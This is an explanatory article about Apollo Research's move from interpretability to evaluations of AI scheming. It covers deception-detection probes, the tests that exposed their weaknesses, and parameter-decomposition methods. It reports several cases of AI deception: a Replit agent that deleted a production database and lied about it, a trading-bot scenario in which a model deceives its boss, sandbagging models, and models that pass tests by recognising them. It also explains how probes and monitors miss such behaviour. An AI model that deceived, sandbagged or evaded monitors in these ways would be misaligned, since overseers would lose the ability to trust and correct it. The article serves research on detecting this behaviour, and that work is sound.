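# Apollo Research's move from interpretability to evaluations of AI scheming

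## Apollo's founding plan and the departure of its interpretability leaders

Apollo Research is an AI safety organisation in London that tests whether advanced AI systems deceive the people who build and use them. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic now let Apollo test new models before release. Marius Hobbhahn, its chief executive, and Lee Sharkey, its first chief strategy officer, launched it with a small group of colleagues in May 2023. For about its first two years, Apollo also had an interpretability team, led by Sharkey, that looked for deception by studying the inner workings of models. Sharkey left in the first half of 2025 for Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, and a year later Apollo no longer listed such a team.

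### What Apollo set out to detect

Apollo's founders worried that a model could seem to pursue the goals its developers intended while secretly pursuing others. Apollo Research (2023) called this deception one of the most important steps in many scenarios of AI catastrophe. Developers decide whether to release a model partly by checking how it behaves. A model that could work out what they hoped to see, and had a reason to show it, would pass the check.

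Strategic deception means deliberately causing a false belief in someone in order to reach a goal, so an honest factual error doesn't count. Scheming is more ambitious, because an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. In a December 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Hobbhahn explains that a scheming system hides what it is doing, has different goals from the ones people wanted it to have, and acts in the world to reach them, in the worrying cases over days or weeks. He thinks a coding agent from the company Replit engaged in deception, but not quite scheming, when it deleted a customer's production database and then lied about it.

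Researchers can look for such conduct with a behavioural evaluation, in which they place a model in a situation and judge it by what it writes and does. They might give it a task that it can finish more easily by lying, run the task many times and count the lies. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer (the "chain of thought"), and evaluators read that too. The method needs little more than the ability to send text to a model and read the reply. Its weakness is that a deceptive model has most reason to behave well when it thinks somebody is testing it. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is, or may be, in a test "evaluation awareness".

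The other way is interpretability, research that explains a model's behaviour by examining its internals. Training sets a neural network's parameters, the numbers that determine what it computes. When the network processes an input, it produces intermediate numbers called activations. "Mechanistic" interpretability tries to use both sets of numbers to identify the computations the model has learned. If researchers could find the computation that leads a model to mislead someone, the model would be much less able to avoid detection by behaving well during a test.

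That kind of work requires white-box access, which is permission to inspect or alter a model's internals as well as send inputs and read outputs. AI companies have reason to be careful about granting it, since anyone who copies the parameters has the model. The work also faces a scientific obstacle called superposition. A network stores more features (roughly, the things it can recognise or represent) than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and a single number inside the network rarely represents a single thing.

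### The plan of May 2023

Apollo called itself an "AI evals research organization" in the first line of its announcement. Evaluation was its stated purpose before it had published anything, contrary to the common picture of an interpretability group that later turned to testing. Apollo announced a research agenda with two arms. The evaluations arm would break deception down into component concepts and capabilities, then design experiments for each part and for the whole. The interpretability arm had a new technique and was continuing older work on superposition. Early experiments looked promising, though Apollo did not yet know whether either approach would work on larger models.

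Apollo planned to combine the two arms later, in one suite of behavioural tests, interpretability and fine-tuning (training a finished model further on chosen examples, here to see what it can be made to do). It kept them apart at first because it judged that interpretability was not yet good enough to use effectively on the best models of the day. Behavioural tests could start at once, and Apollo hoped to run pilots with AI companies as soon as possible. Meanwhile, the interpretability researchers planned to scale up their experiments and "fail fast", so that Apollo could either invest more in the work or drop it.

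The founders also predicted that sufficiently capable models would fool all behavioural evaluations, making some degree of white-box access necessary. This prediction made the interpretability arm important, because something else had to be ready by the time the behavioural tests stopped working. Apollo didn't say when this would happen or at what level of capability, so the prediction is hard to judge right or wrong. By the founders' own reasoning, though, an Apollo with only its evaluations arm would depend on a method that would eventually stop working.

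In a hiring post from August 2023, Apollo Research repeated the argument in milder form, saying that examining a model's internals together with its behaviour gives stronger assurance of safety than examining behaviour alone. It hoped to make one to three job offers for interpretability and two to four for evaluations. Mikita Balesni and Jérémy Scheurer ran the evaluations work with guidance from Hobbhahn. Lucius Bushnaq and Dan Braun ran interpretability with guidance from Sharkey. Apollo thought both teams had a good agenda and needed only more people to carry it out faster.

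At least one large funder saw interpretability as central to Apollo. In June 2023 Open Philanthropy, a major backer of AI safety research, recommended a grant of $1,535,480 for Apollo's startup costs. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* described an organisation that would study how to evaluate models "with a focus on interpretability and detecting whether models are deceptive". For a later grant of $2,178,700, Open Philanthropy described Apollo simply as an organisation that develops evaluations. This difference may not mean much, because the later grant was for general support, which Apollo could presumably spend on either interpretability or evaluations.

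### Eighteen months of interpretability

The interpretability team published three papers in the first year, which Apollo Research (2024) summarised in its one-year update. One improved the training of sparse autoencoders, which express a network's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each direction means something a person can recognise. Another was theoretical and proposed making networks easier to interpret by using the fact that many different parameter settings can produce the same behaviour. The third turned that theory into a method, the Local Interaction Basis, and tested it, with mostly negative results.

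Apollo Research said this had gone slowly partly because the team had tried to build a new framework and a technique to go with it in about nine months, which made it hard to check the parts separately. The team had also moved to large models before it was sure of its results on toy ones. That admission is awkward because the founding plan had relied on scaling up quickly to find out whether the ideas were any good. For the first six months, the team had shared none of its interpretability work, for fear of helping others build more capable AI. The lack of outside feedback did more harm than Apollo had expected, and it was unsure afterwards whether secrecy had been the right decision.

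The evaluations team had an easier time finding governments and companies that wanted its work. At the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, it showed that a language model under pressure can strategically deceive its user. The British government's AI Safety Institute contracted Apollo to build deception tests, and OpenAI had Apollo test a fine-tuning service before launch. The team had also hoped to show from end to end how a model could become deceptively aligned through training, but had to shrink that project drastically.

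Apollo was still working on interpretability at the end of 2024. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024), dated 13 December, listed three interpretability projects: a new method for decomposing a network's parameters, an attempt to detect deception from activations with simple classifiers, and work on the field as a whole. For the third, a large philanthropic donor had commissioned a proposal for a programme to support mechanistic interpretability, and Sharkey was writing an accompanying review of the field's open problems.

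Apollo wanted to expand. It argued that most interpretability research followed directions the frontier AI companies were also pursuing, and that someone outside those companies should be improving and attacking the methods. "We would like to become that organization," Apollo Research wrote, and it was looking for a large funder to help it do so. It also hoped to establish white-box evaluations as a useful and eventually required safety tool, a goal it had set in the same words six months earlier. Sharkey signed the update as chief strategy officer. Apollo had probably not yet decided to close its interpretability arm, unless it was being disingenuous with its donors.

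The same update describes opposing pressures. Apollo had enough money for about nine months, and its leaders still spent a lot of their time raising more. They wanted long-term commitments of seven figures a year but had not found them. They also wanted to pay "less uncompetitive salaries". Demand for tests kept growing. Apollo had tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release, was expanding its work with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and was starting partnerships with Amazon and Microsoft.

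### The departures

Sharkey left Apollo between late January and early June 2025. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), from late January, lists Apollo as the affiliation of Sharkey, Bushnaq, Stefan Heimersheim and three other authors. In early June, Daniel Filan introduced Sharkey in episode *41* of the podcast AXRP as a researcher at Goodfire who had "recently left" Apollo. Sharkey now leads a team at Goodfire that continues the work on parameters he began at Apollo, according to *Lee Sharkey*, a profile on the site of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Bushnaq works with him as a joint mentor in the same programme.

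Heimersheim instead joined the research organisation FAR.AI. In the autumn, FAR.AI welcomed him among its new staff in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (FAR.AI, 2025). He stayed until February 2026, then moved to Google DeepMind (FAR.AI, *Stefan Heimersheim*). So the team dispersed over some months, and one company's recruiting can't explain every departure.

Apollo did not rebuild the team. When Wiblin asked about vacancies in December 2025, Hobbhahn listed research scientists and engineers for work on scheming, software engineers, someone to build demonstrations for policymakers, and a security officer. *Apollo Update May 2026* describes the organisation's teams for scheming research, monitoring and governance, but no interpretability team. Hobbhahn's forum profile, *Marius Hobbhahn*, also changed. In early 2025 he wrote there that he mostly worked on evaluations but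 was also interested in interpretability. The later version omits that whole sentence and gives his goal as understanding scheming and building tools to detect and mitigate it.

### Stated reasons and plausible ones

Neither Apollo nor Hobbhahn nor Sharkey appears to have explained the departures publicly. It isn't clear whether Apollo decided to stop funding the work before or after the researchers decided to do it elsewhere.

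The closest thing to a stated reason for the move was published before it. In *What's the short timeline plan?*, posted on 2 January 2025, Hobbhahn (2025) asked what AI companies should do if AI could replace a top researcher at one of them by 2027, which was his median guess. With only two or three years left, he thought it prudent to assume no major breakthrough in interpretability. He therefore called working out the fundamentals first "too risky of a bet" and put that research in the second layer of his plan, below monitoring, evaluations, security and a better understanding of scheming. But he wrote in a personal capacity, and he wanted fundamental research to continue. He also included simple white-box tools in the top layer, such as linear probes, which are classifiers that detect a single property, such as deception, from a model's activations. The post shows how Apollo's chief executive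 ranked the work at the start of the year in which Sharkey left, but it doesn't show that he acted on the ranking.

He was still sceptical of interpretability at the end of the year. He told Wiblin that it "currently doesn't really work" and could only be added to the other defences against scheming later. He thought mechanistic interpretability was slightly overrepresented in AI safety relative to research on scheming, and said the same of capability evaluations, a field Apollo had helped to build. But he also thought every branch of AI safety had far too few people.

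Sharkey argued for continuing interpretability research because behavioural evidence is limited. He told Filan that anyone looking for the mechanisms of deception in a model currently has to look at how it behaves, and that studying the parts of the parameters that produce the behaviour might support firmer claims about what the model would do in general. He hoped to have a method that scales to large models in three months to three years. The later end of that range falls after the date by which Hobbhahn wanted defences in place, which suggests a possible disagreement, though neither man has described the split in those terms.

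Money is at least as plausible an explanation for Sharkey's move, and it does not require a quarrel. This is an inference from dates and sums. Apollo had reported in 2024 that tight funding limited its ability to hire and keep people, some of whom took jobs in industry instead. Its plan to become an interpretability centre depended on a large donor. On 17 April 2025, within the period in which Sharkey moved, Goodfire announced a $50 million investment round for interpretability research. The two organisations already had a link through Tom McGrath, who was one of Apollo's three official advisers in 2024 and was writing about safety for Goodfire by that December. Apollo would have found it hard to match what Goodfire could offer a researcher who wanted to spend years on an unproven method.

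Demand from AI companies explains why Apollo could give up its interpretability arm and still grow. In 2023 the founders said they might one day sell both auditing services and interpretability tools, though they worried that the profit motive could harm their judgement. Customers wanted the auditing. When Apollo became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a social mission written into its charter, it cited fast-growing demand for its safety research and evaluations (Apollo Research, 2026). The first product it set out to build was a monitor for AI coding agents.

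## What interpretability could and could not do in early 2025

Apollo's interpretability researchers published two substantial papers in the first weeks of 2025. One tested whether a simple tool could detect a large model deceiving people. The other, the review of open problems that Sharkey had been writing with researchers across the field, helps explain why the tool did worse in later tests than in Apollo's own.

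### How Apollo's probe worked

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (February 2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues, including Heimersheim and Hobbhahn, looked for deception in the activations of Meta's open-weight Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They tried several kinds of probe, including one built on sparse autoencoder features. Ordinary logistic regression did best, according to the summary in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026).

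The main training set contained no spontaneous lies. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains that the researchers fed simple factual statements to the model twice each, as though the model had written them. One copy followed an instruction to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The researchers ignored the last five tokens (words or pieces of words) of each statement, so the probe was trained on "The blue whale is the..." but not on "largest" or "smallest", and couldn't learn to recognise false facts. The remaining text was the same in both copies, so any difference in the activations had to come from the instruction.

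At a chosen layer, the model produces a vector of activations, x, for each token. Logistic regression learns weights w and a constant b so that the score w·x + b is high after the deceptive instruction and low after the honest one. To judge a new response, the researchers average the scores of its tokens and compare the average with a threshold. They set the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of the responses in Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests and answers. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes the procedure. The 1% false-alarm rate therefore applies to text that has nothing to do with deception, and the rate could be much higher for honest text about lying.

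The tests were more realistic than the training data. In one, the model played a trading bot that received an illegal tip, could trade on it, and then had to explain the trade to its boss. Another involved sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on an ability test. Others were role-playing scenarios in which a character had a reason to lie.

Natarajan and colleagues report that the probe's AUROC on such tests is above 0.96. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Apollo reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at the 1% threshold.

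The detection rate was fragile. When Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe, they could match Apollo's figure only by copying an apparent error in its released code. The code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens across all the ordinary responses, but the probe judges a response by its average token score. When they set the threshold using averages instead, detection on the role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%. Apollo had warned that small choices, such as which layer to read, could greatly change how much the probe caught.

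A probe can have a high AUROC and still have this problem. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979, but it detected only 18.9% of the deceptive runs when the threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of neutral turns. Raising that limit to 2% increased detection to 56.8%.

In December 2024, Apollo Research wrote that its preliminary results supported using probes as one more mechanism in a "defense in depth" (several imperfect safeguards used together), but that probes were not reliable enough on their own. For example, if a company ran the probe on a million responses, 100 of them deceptive, then at the rates Apollo first reported it would catch about 96 and wrongly flag about 10,000. A single flag would therefore be weak evidence of deception. But a person or a second monitor can check 10,000 responses far more easily than a million, and the probe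 may catch something that a monitor reading only the text would miss.

A developer needs more than that to make a safety case, a structured argument that deploying a system is unlikely to cause significant harm. Apollo Research's *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024) accepted that developers could at that time monitor scheming by reading what models wrote. If models learned to scheme without leaving readable traces, a safety case would need interpretability good enough to monitor their internal reasoning. Apollo said nobody had shown any existing technique to be robust enough for this. The probe experiment, about three months later, gave Apollo little reason to revise that assessment.

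### Later tests of deception probes

Several groups have since tested Apollo's probes on cases that separate deception from things that often accompany it. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two of the probes on honest text that looked deceptive, such as open sarcasm, a game of giving only wrong answers, and an actor's rehearsal of a deceptive line. The probes often flagged this text as deceptive. Apollo had acknowledged that its probes could detect the topic of deception rather than the act.

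*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) found a more specific fault, using the same Llama model. The model answered factual questions once as a normal assistant and once in a role such as a flat-earther. Apollo's main probe separated the true answers from the false ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.862. But the true and false answers followed different prompts, so a probe could succeed by distinguishing the prompts. When both answers followed the same role-play prompt, the AUROC fell to 0.438, slightly worse than chance. In another test, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer obeyed it. The probe scored 0.170, meaning it usually rated the wrong answer as more honest.

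Better training data can fix some of this, so Apollo's method was more promising than its particular probe. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new linear probe on simple facts, adding examples in which the instructions demanded a false answer, and it scored 0.976 on the role-play test that Apollo's probe had failed. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports the strongest results so far, from probes trained on up to 152,980 examples. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe for each AI agent flagged more of the steps after sabotage began than a monitor built on the language model Kimi K3 did. On one large Qwen model, the gap was 25 to 28 percentage points.

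More varied training data doesn't always help, though. Cooney and colleagues retrained Apollo's probe on a wider range of deceptive instructions and found that its median accuracy across models fell slightly. Natarajan and colleagues doubt that one probe can cover every kind of deception. On the much smaller Gemma 2 9B, their best single probe raised the average AUROC by 0.032 over Apollo's recipe, while using the best probe for each test raised it by 0.108. The larger gain is an upper limit, because they chose the probe for each test after seeing the results. A developer could also get that gain only by already knowing what kind of deception to expect.

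The most worrying results come from models that researchers have trained to hide something. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, made 13 of these. One believes that its user is a woman and uses feminine forms when translating her words into French, but denies knowing her gender when she asks. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, and is 0.5 by chance. Apollo's probe scored a median of 0.85 when a prompt told ordinary models to lie, but 0.52 on the trained models. It also failed when the secret about gender came from a prompt instead of training, so training can't be the whole explanation. The probe seems not to detect this sort of lie. A language model that read the chain of thought did much better, at 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only examples where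 the written reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

A similar probe gave mixed results in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), in which one team trained models to underperform and another tried to identify them. The probe's scores were clearly raised on one sandbagging model, Cedar. On another, Oak, they were no higher when the model was sandbagging than when it had the password that restored its full ability. The probe also responded to harmless behaviours that the first team had added as distractions, and the second team found no clean way to correct for them.

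### The shortage of good examples

A probe that misses Oak's sandbagging hasn't necessarily failed. Oak may have learned to give bad answers without representing them as deceptive, in which case there was no representation of deception for the probe to detect.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) turned this worry into a general objection. Chughtai had worked on Apollo's probe before moving to Google DeepMind. The paper argues that researchers can't yet evaluate a detector of strategic deception because they lack examples they can confidently label. A model deceives strategically only if it acts to influence somebody's beliefs. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may only be acting on reflex, as an opossum does when it plays dead. To tell reflex from strategic deception, researchers have to change what the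 model knows about its audience and see whether its behaviour changes too.

Role-play makes labelling deception harder. In the insider-trading test, the model plays a trading bot called Alpha, with an elaborate background. It may be trying to fool its boss, or it may treat the exchange as fiction in which no real person is deceived. Prompts can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, they found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim, and concluded that Gemini might believe it.

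The disagreement affects how probes are tested. Gupta and colleagues count a false statement as honest when the model is playing a medieval peasant, since the character knows no better. Von Klinski and colleagues count a false statement as a lie when the model is playing a medieval physician, because it contradicts what the model says as a normal assistant. A probe that passed one test would tend to fail the other. Both definitions are defensible, but they suit different purposes. A company that wants to protect users from false information has good reason to flag the physician, whereas someone looking for a scheming model does not.

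Researchers can get clearer labels by using only cases in which a model writes in its reasoning that it intends to deceive. Smith and colleagues think this is sound for current models, but it leaves out deception that never appears in writing, which is where developers most need a probe. Cooney and colleagues accept that their own method is circular, since proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. Probes may still work on real scheming, but good scores on today's tests are weak evidence that they will.

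### The unsolved steps in reverse engineering

Sharkey and colleagues prepared their review for the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, with authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and many other institutions. They describe two approaches to explaining a network. In concept-based interpretability, researchers start with a human idea, such as deception, and look for something in the network that corresponds to it, as Apollo did with its probe. In reverse engineering, they start with the network itself, decompose it into parts, describe what each part does, and test those descriptions. This can reveal methods that nobody thought to look for. For instance, one small network had learned to do modular addition (the kind used on a clock face) with Fourier transforms, a method its researchers understood only afterwards.

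The first problem was decomposition, because nobody had established what a model's parts are. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, as do attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. Whole layers are too coarse. Researchers had mostly turned to sparse autoencoders, which approximate a model's activations on each input using a few features from a learned dictionary.

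The rebuilt activations lose a lot of information. When OpenAI's researchers inserted a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features into GPT-4, the model's ability to predict text fell to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. Larger dictionaries reduce the error but take more computing power, and a large enough dictionary could give every example its own feature, which would explain nothing. The features also depend on the text used to train the autoencoder. Autoencoders trained on general text usually lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chats have one. Researchers also use sparsity as a stand-in for meaning, but a feature can be rare without being meaningful.

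Sharkey and colleagues also raise a deeper objection. Sparse autoencoders describe the activations that enter and leave a network's mechanisms, but the parameters implement the mechanisms themselves. This objection was a main motive for parameter decomposition, the alternative Apollo was already developing.

In the next step, description, researchers can easily see what they expect to see. They commonly collect the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and look for a common theme. In one experiment with the language model BERT, people gave the same direction in its activations very different meanings depending on which collection of text the examples came from. Validation should catch such mistakes, but Sharkey and colleagues write that the field has often treated hypotheses as conclusions. They want an explanation to predict what a network will do, including when it will fail. Ideally,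 it would also help with a practical task more than simpler methods do, which interpretability tools had not consistently done. Later in 2025, *The Secret Agenda* reported that researchers could not use autoencoder features labelled as deception to prevent clear cases of strategic lying. The labels may have been wrong, or the lying may not have corresponded to single features.

Concept-based work does not require decomposing the whole network, but a probe can find only the concept that its makers chose and labelled. It also finds correlations, so the activations it detects may reliably accompany deception without helping to cause it. Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommend treating a probe's result as a hypothesis, which researchers can test by changing the activations and watching what the model does. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that activations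 that can be used to detect deception cannot always be used to control it. This may not matter if a probe serves only as an alarm, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to explain why the model lied.

### Statements, intentions and goals

Sharkey and colleagues were fairly optimistic about monitoring models for unsafe thinking. They thought tests using a model's internals were probably already feasible, even with shallow tools. A detector that can't distinguish recognising deception from producing it will still flag both, so it may catch the dangerous kind. Later evidence mostly supports them on detecting deceptive statements. Well-trained probes can often detect when a model says something that contradicts what it would otherwise say, and they sometimes outperform monitors that use only the text. Because the probes are shallow tools, they also raise false alarms on sarcasm and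 rehearsed lines.

Apollo wanted to detect an intention to deceive, so it trained the probe on identical text under different instructions. Natarajan and colleagues believe that such probes do capture intention, but the evidence is suggestive at best. In their experiments, the wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts only 2.5%. This shows only that the probe detects something set by the instructions, which might equally be a role or a command to obey. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that it is intention, because its detector separated truthful answers from instructed deception almost perfectly, but barely from deception that no instruction had asked for. Apollo's insider-trading result is better evidence of intention, since nobody tells the model to lie there, though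 the model may still be playing a role.

No probe result comes close to identifying a lasting goal. A probe reads the activations from one response, while a goal should affect what a model does in many situations. Inferring goals from behaviour is also hard. Smith and colleagues point out that biologists can assume an animal wants food or safety and then infer what it believes, but nobody knows which drives, if any, to assume in a language model. Cooney and colleagues add that a model could have a harmful goal without being aware enough of it to report it honestly, so even a perfect lie detector might miss it. They consider high-confidence claims about a model's beliefs, including beliefs about its own goals, well beyond current methods.

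Sharkey and colleagues discuss goals as part of predicting a model's behaviour, which they consider harder than monitoring it. A finite set of tests can't show everything a model might do in new circumstances. Researchers could predict its behaviour far more widely if they understood its goals, which Sharkey and colleagues take to be the internal mechanisms that determine its plans and actions. At the extreme, researchers could rule out any mechanism that would make the model misbehave deliberately. That would require a complete list of the network's parts and a good account of what they do. The closest result to such a guarantee that Sharkey and colleagues could cite was a proof of how accurately a one-layer network performs an artificial task, and that proof had taken great effort.

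## Lee Sharkey's parameter decomposition

Sharkey's team at Apollo was already trying to produce such a list of parts. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, January 2025) proposed a way to split a network's parameters into the separate mechanisms it has learned. The team has since replaced that method twice, and the latest version, which it published from Goodfire in May 2026, works on a small language model.

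### Why split the parameters

Sharkey explained to Filan that sparse autoencoders deal with the results of a network's computations, while parameter decomposition deals with the computations themselves. A list of the features active on some input doesn't show which part of the network produced them or what the network does with them next.

Suppose a network stores the fact that the sky is blue using neurons scattered over several layers. All the network's parameters can be written as one long vector, θ*, and Braun and colleagues contend that a single vector of the same length implements this fact. Changing the network along that vector should change the output when the input calls for the fact, and removing the vector should have no effect when the input doesn't.

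Working with parameters also limits how much the researchers can invent, because the components have to add up to the original network. A method therefore can't keep adding narrower components, as a larger autoencoder can.

Parameter decomposition assumes that a network has separable mechanisms. Sharkey told Filan he was undecided whether there is one true decomposition or only a shortest and simplest description. His team therefore began with toy networks, for which it had a good idea of the right answer.

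### The first method, APD

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) starts with n components, P₁ to Pₙ, each as large as the whole network and filled with random numbers. Training adjusts them to meet three demands:

- **Faithfulness:** the components add up to the network, so P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ ≈ θ*. The loss (the quantity that training reduces) is the mean squared difference between the two sides.
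- **Minimality:** few components are needed on any input x. If κ(x) is the sum of the k most important components for x, the output f(x; κ(x)) should match the original output f(x; θ*).
- **Simplicity:** each component has low rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it can write to, and APD tries to minimise the total rank of the matrices in the active components.

Without the simplicity requirement, a single component identical to the whole network would be a perfect solution. Rank takes only whole-number values, so it is hard to train on directly. APD instead penalises each matrix's singular values, raised to a power between 0 and 1. These values measure how strongly the matrix acts in each direction.

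Each training step makes four passes through the network. The first runs the input forward to get an output. The second runs backward and calculates how sensitive each number in the output is to every parameter. Combining these sensitivities with the values in a component gives that component's "attribution", an estimate of how much it contributed to the output. The third pass runs the input forward again using only the k components with the highest attributions. The fourth runs backward and adjusts those components so that their joint output moves closer to the original one.

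The smallest test was a network that has to squeeze five features through two dimensions, which is a simple case of superposition. Its matrix W has a column for each feature, and training often arranges the columns like the corners of a regular polygon. For a pentagon with columns of length 1, W is roughly:

```
1.00   0.31  -0.81  -0.81   0.31
0.00   0.95   0.59  -0.59  -0.95
```

If only the first feature is present, the input is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), and multiplying it by W gives the first column of W, (1, 0). To recover the features, the network multiplies this by the transpose of W and gets (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31). The last four numbers are interference, which the network removes with a small negative bias and a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

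Only the first column of W did any useful work on this input. A natural first component is therefore that column with zeros everywhere else:

```
1.00   0      0      0      0
0.00   0      0      0      0
```

The other four components each keep one of the remaining columns. All five have rank one and add up to W, and an input with one feature needs only one of them. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix, could not find these five components because W has rank two, so it would give at most two parts.

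APD found these five components almost exactly. Its columns pointed in nearly the same directions as the true ones, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 out of a maximum of 1, though they were about 11% too short. APD also worked on a network that computes 100 simple functions with 50 neurons, and on a version that spreads the computation over two layers, although more of the components mixed two functions in the two-layer version.

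The method needed far too much memory for a real model. Each component took as much memory as the network itself, so in the worst case total memory grew with the square of the network's size. The method was also very sensitive to its settings. Researchers had to choose k, the number of active components, before they knew how many mechanisms the network used. Even the five-feature example worked only with a special adjustment to the attribution calculation.

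### Rank-one pieces and random removal

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, dealt with both problems in June 2025. They had done most of the work at Apollo, though all three were at Goodfire by then. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + uₙvₙᵀ

The vector v determines what a piece reads from the incoming activations, and u determines what it writes. A 768 by 3,072 matrix has about 2.4 million entries, but a rank-one piece of it needs only 3,840 numbers. The number of pieces can exceed the rank of the matrix, as in the pentagon. But a mechanism spread over several layers now comes out as several pieces, which researchers then have to group.

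SPD also dropped attributions and the fixed k. It trains small auxiliary networks to predict each piece's causal importance, g, on each input. A piece with g = 1 is necessary for the output, and one with g = 0 should be removable. SPD tests the prediction by multiplying every piece by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. An important piece always stays whole, while an unimportant one might stay, disappear or shrink to any size in between. Training pushes the output of this randomly damaged network towards the original output. A separate penalty on g discourages the method from calling everything important.

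SPD recovered the expected mechanisms in all of APD's toy networks and in two harder ones that were impractical to decompose with APD. These networks were still far simpler than a language model. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) tried the approach on GPT-2 small, using just two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. It also identified a risk that when so little of a model is decomposed, training can write new computation into the unused pieces.

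### Why pieces must be removable in any combination

Suppose piece A raises the model's score for the word "her" by 5 and piece B lowers it by 5. If researchers remove only A, the score falls by 5. If they remove both, the score stays the same, so neither seems to matter. But both pieces affect the score on this input, so a faithful account of the computation has to include them.

A worse failure is possible if researchers only ever remove all the unimportant components together. A method could create a separate component for each training example that gives the right output on that example, and label it unimportant on all the others. The result would be a giant lookup table that reproduces every output perfectly but has no connection to how the network works. Leaving some of the supposedly unimportant components switched on would expose this failure, because they would interfere with the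 output.

SPD's random removal tests some of these combinations, but it can easily miss the most damaging ones. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) added a search for them. Its method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), adjusts the values of m, within the range from g to 1, to make the output as different as possible from the original. It then trains the pieces and the predictions of importance to keep the output close to the original even with those values. VPD keeps the random test and adds a penalty on pieces that are important too often, because a single rank-one piece can otherwise combine two unrelated functions. Any difference between the sum of the pieces and the original matrix goes into a remainder, which always counts as unimportant.

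### What VPD found in a language model

The team trained a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and decomposed its 24 weight matrices, which hold about 28 million of them. It did not decompose the parameters that convert tokens into vectors and back. VPD had 38,912 pieces available and used about 10,000. At each token position, an average of 205 pieces had an importance above zero.

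Bushnaq and colleagues tested how much of the model the pieces captured by running it with different sets of pieces and leaving out the remainder. The loss in the table measures how badly the model predicts the next token. "Compute recovered" is the share of the original training compute the model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Pieces kept | Loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
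| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant pieces randomly reduced | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The 82% figure is the least informative because it comes from using every piece on every input, which explains nothing about any particular input. The method is meant to explain what the model does at a given token with about 205 pieces. With only those pieces, the model predicts text as well as it did after 11.8% of its training. That is still a respectable result for the field. OpenAI's sparse autoencoder for GPT-4 replaced only one layer and did about as well, though comparing such different models is risky.

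The decomposition did worse on adversarial tests. The researchers measured the change in the model's predictions with KL divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical. After 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination of removals, the divergence was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25.3, and the decomposition had clearly failed. This means that some pieces VPD labels unimportant matter a great deal in combination, which is a problem for anyone relying on that label to show that a dangerous mechanism was inactive. It doesn't make the model itself unreliable, because nobody runs it with pieces missing in ordinary use.

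Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is the right aim, because an adversary can exploit random interference between pieces that really are unused. They don't have a satisfactory answer to how much robustness is enough.

Given "The princess lost", the model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her". Bushnaq and colleagues found six pieces that could make this prediction by themselves, in two pathways. One carries information about femaleness forward from "princess", and the other responds to "lost" by making a pronoun more likely. Removing the other pieces at random raised the probability of "her" to 0.969, but removing them adversarially lowered it to below 0.0005. A search for pieces that could withstand adversarial removal of the rest kept 150, and even then the probability dropped to 0.443. The six-piece account is easy to understand but leaves out most of the computation.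 Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many published explanations of model behaviour, which other researchers did not test this way, have the same fault.

The researchers also compared VPD with transcoders, which imitate a network's layers using sparsely active features. VPD lost less accuracy for a given number of active parts, under three ways of counting them. However, VPD trains on the model's final output, while transcoders usually train on one layer at a time. When both methods were given the same objectives, VPD no longer had a clear lead, though it still did better when tested on an objective it wasn't trained on. A firmer advantage is that VPD didn't split features. Giving it up to four times as many pieces barely changed the number it used, whereas larger transcoders kept producing more features.

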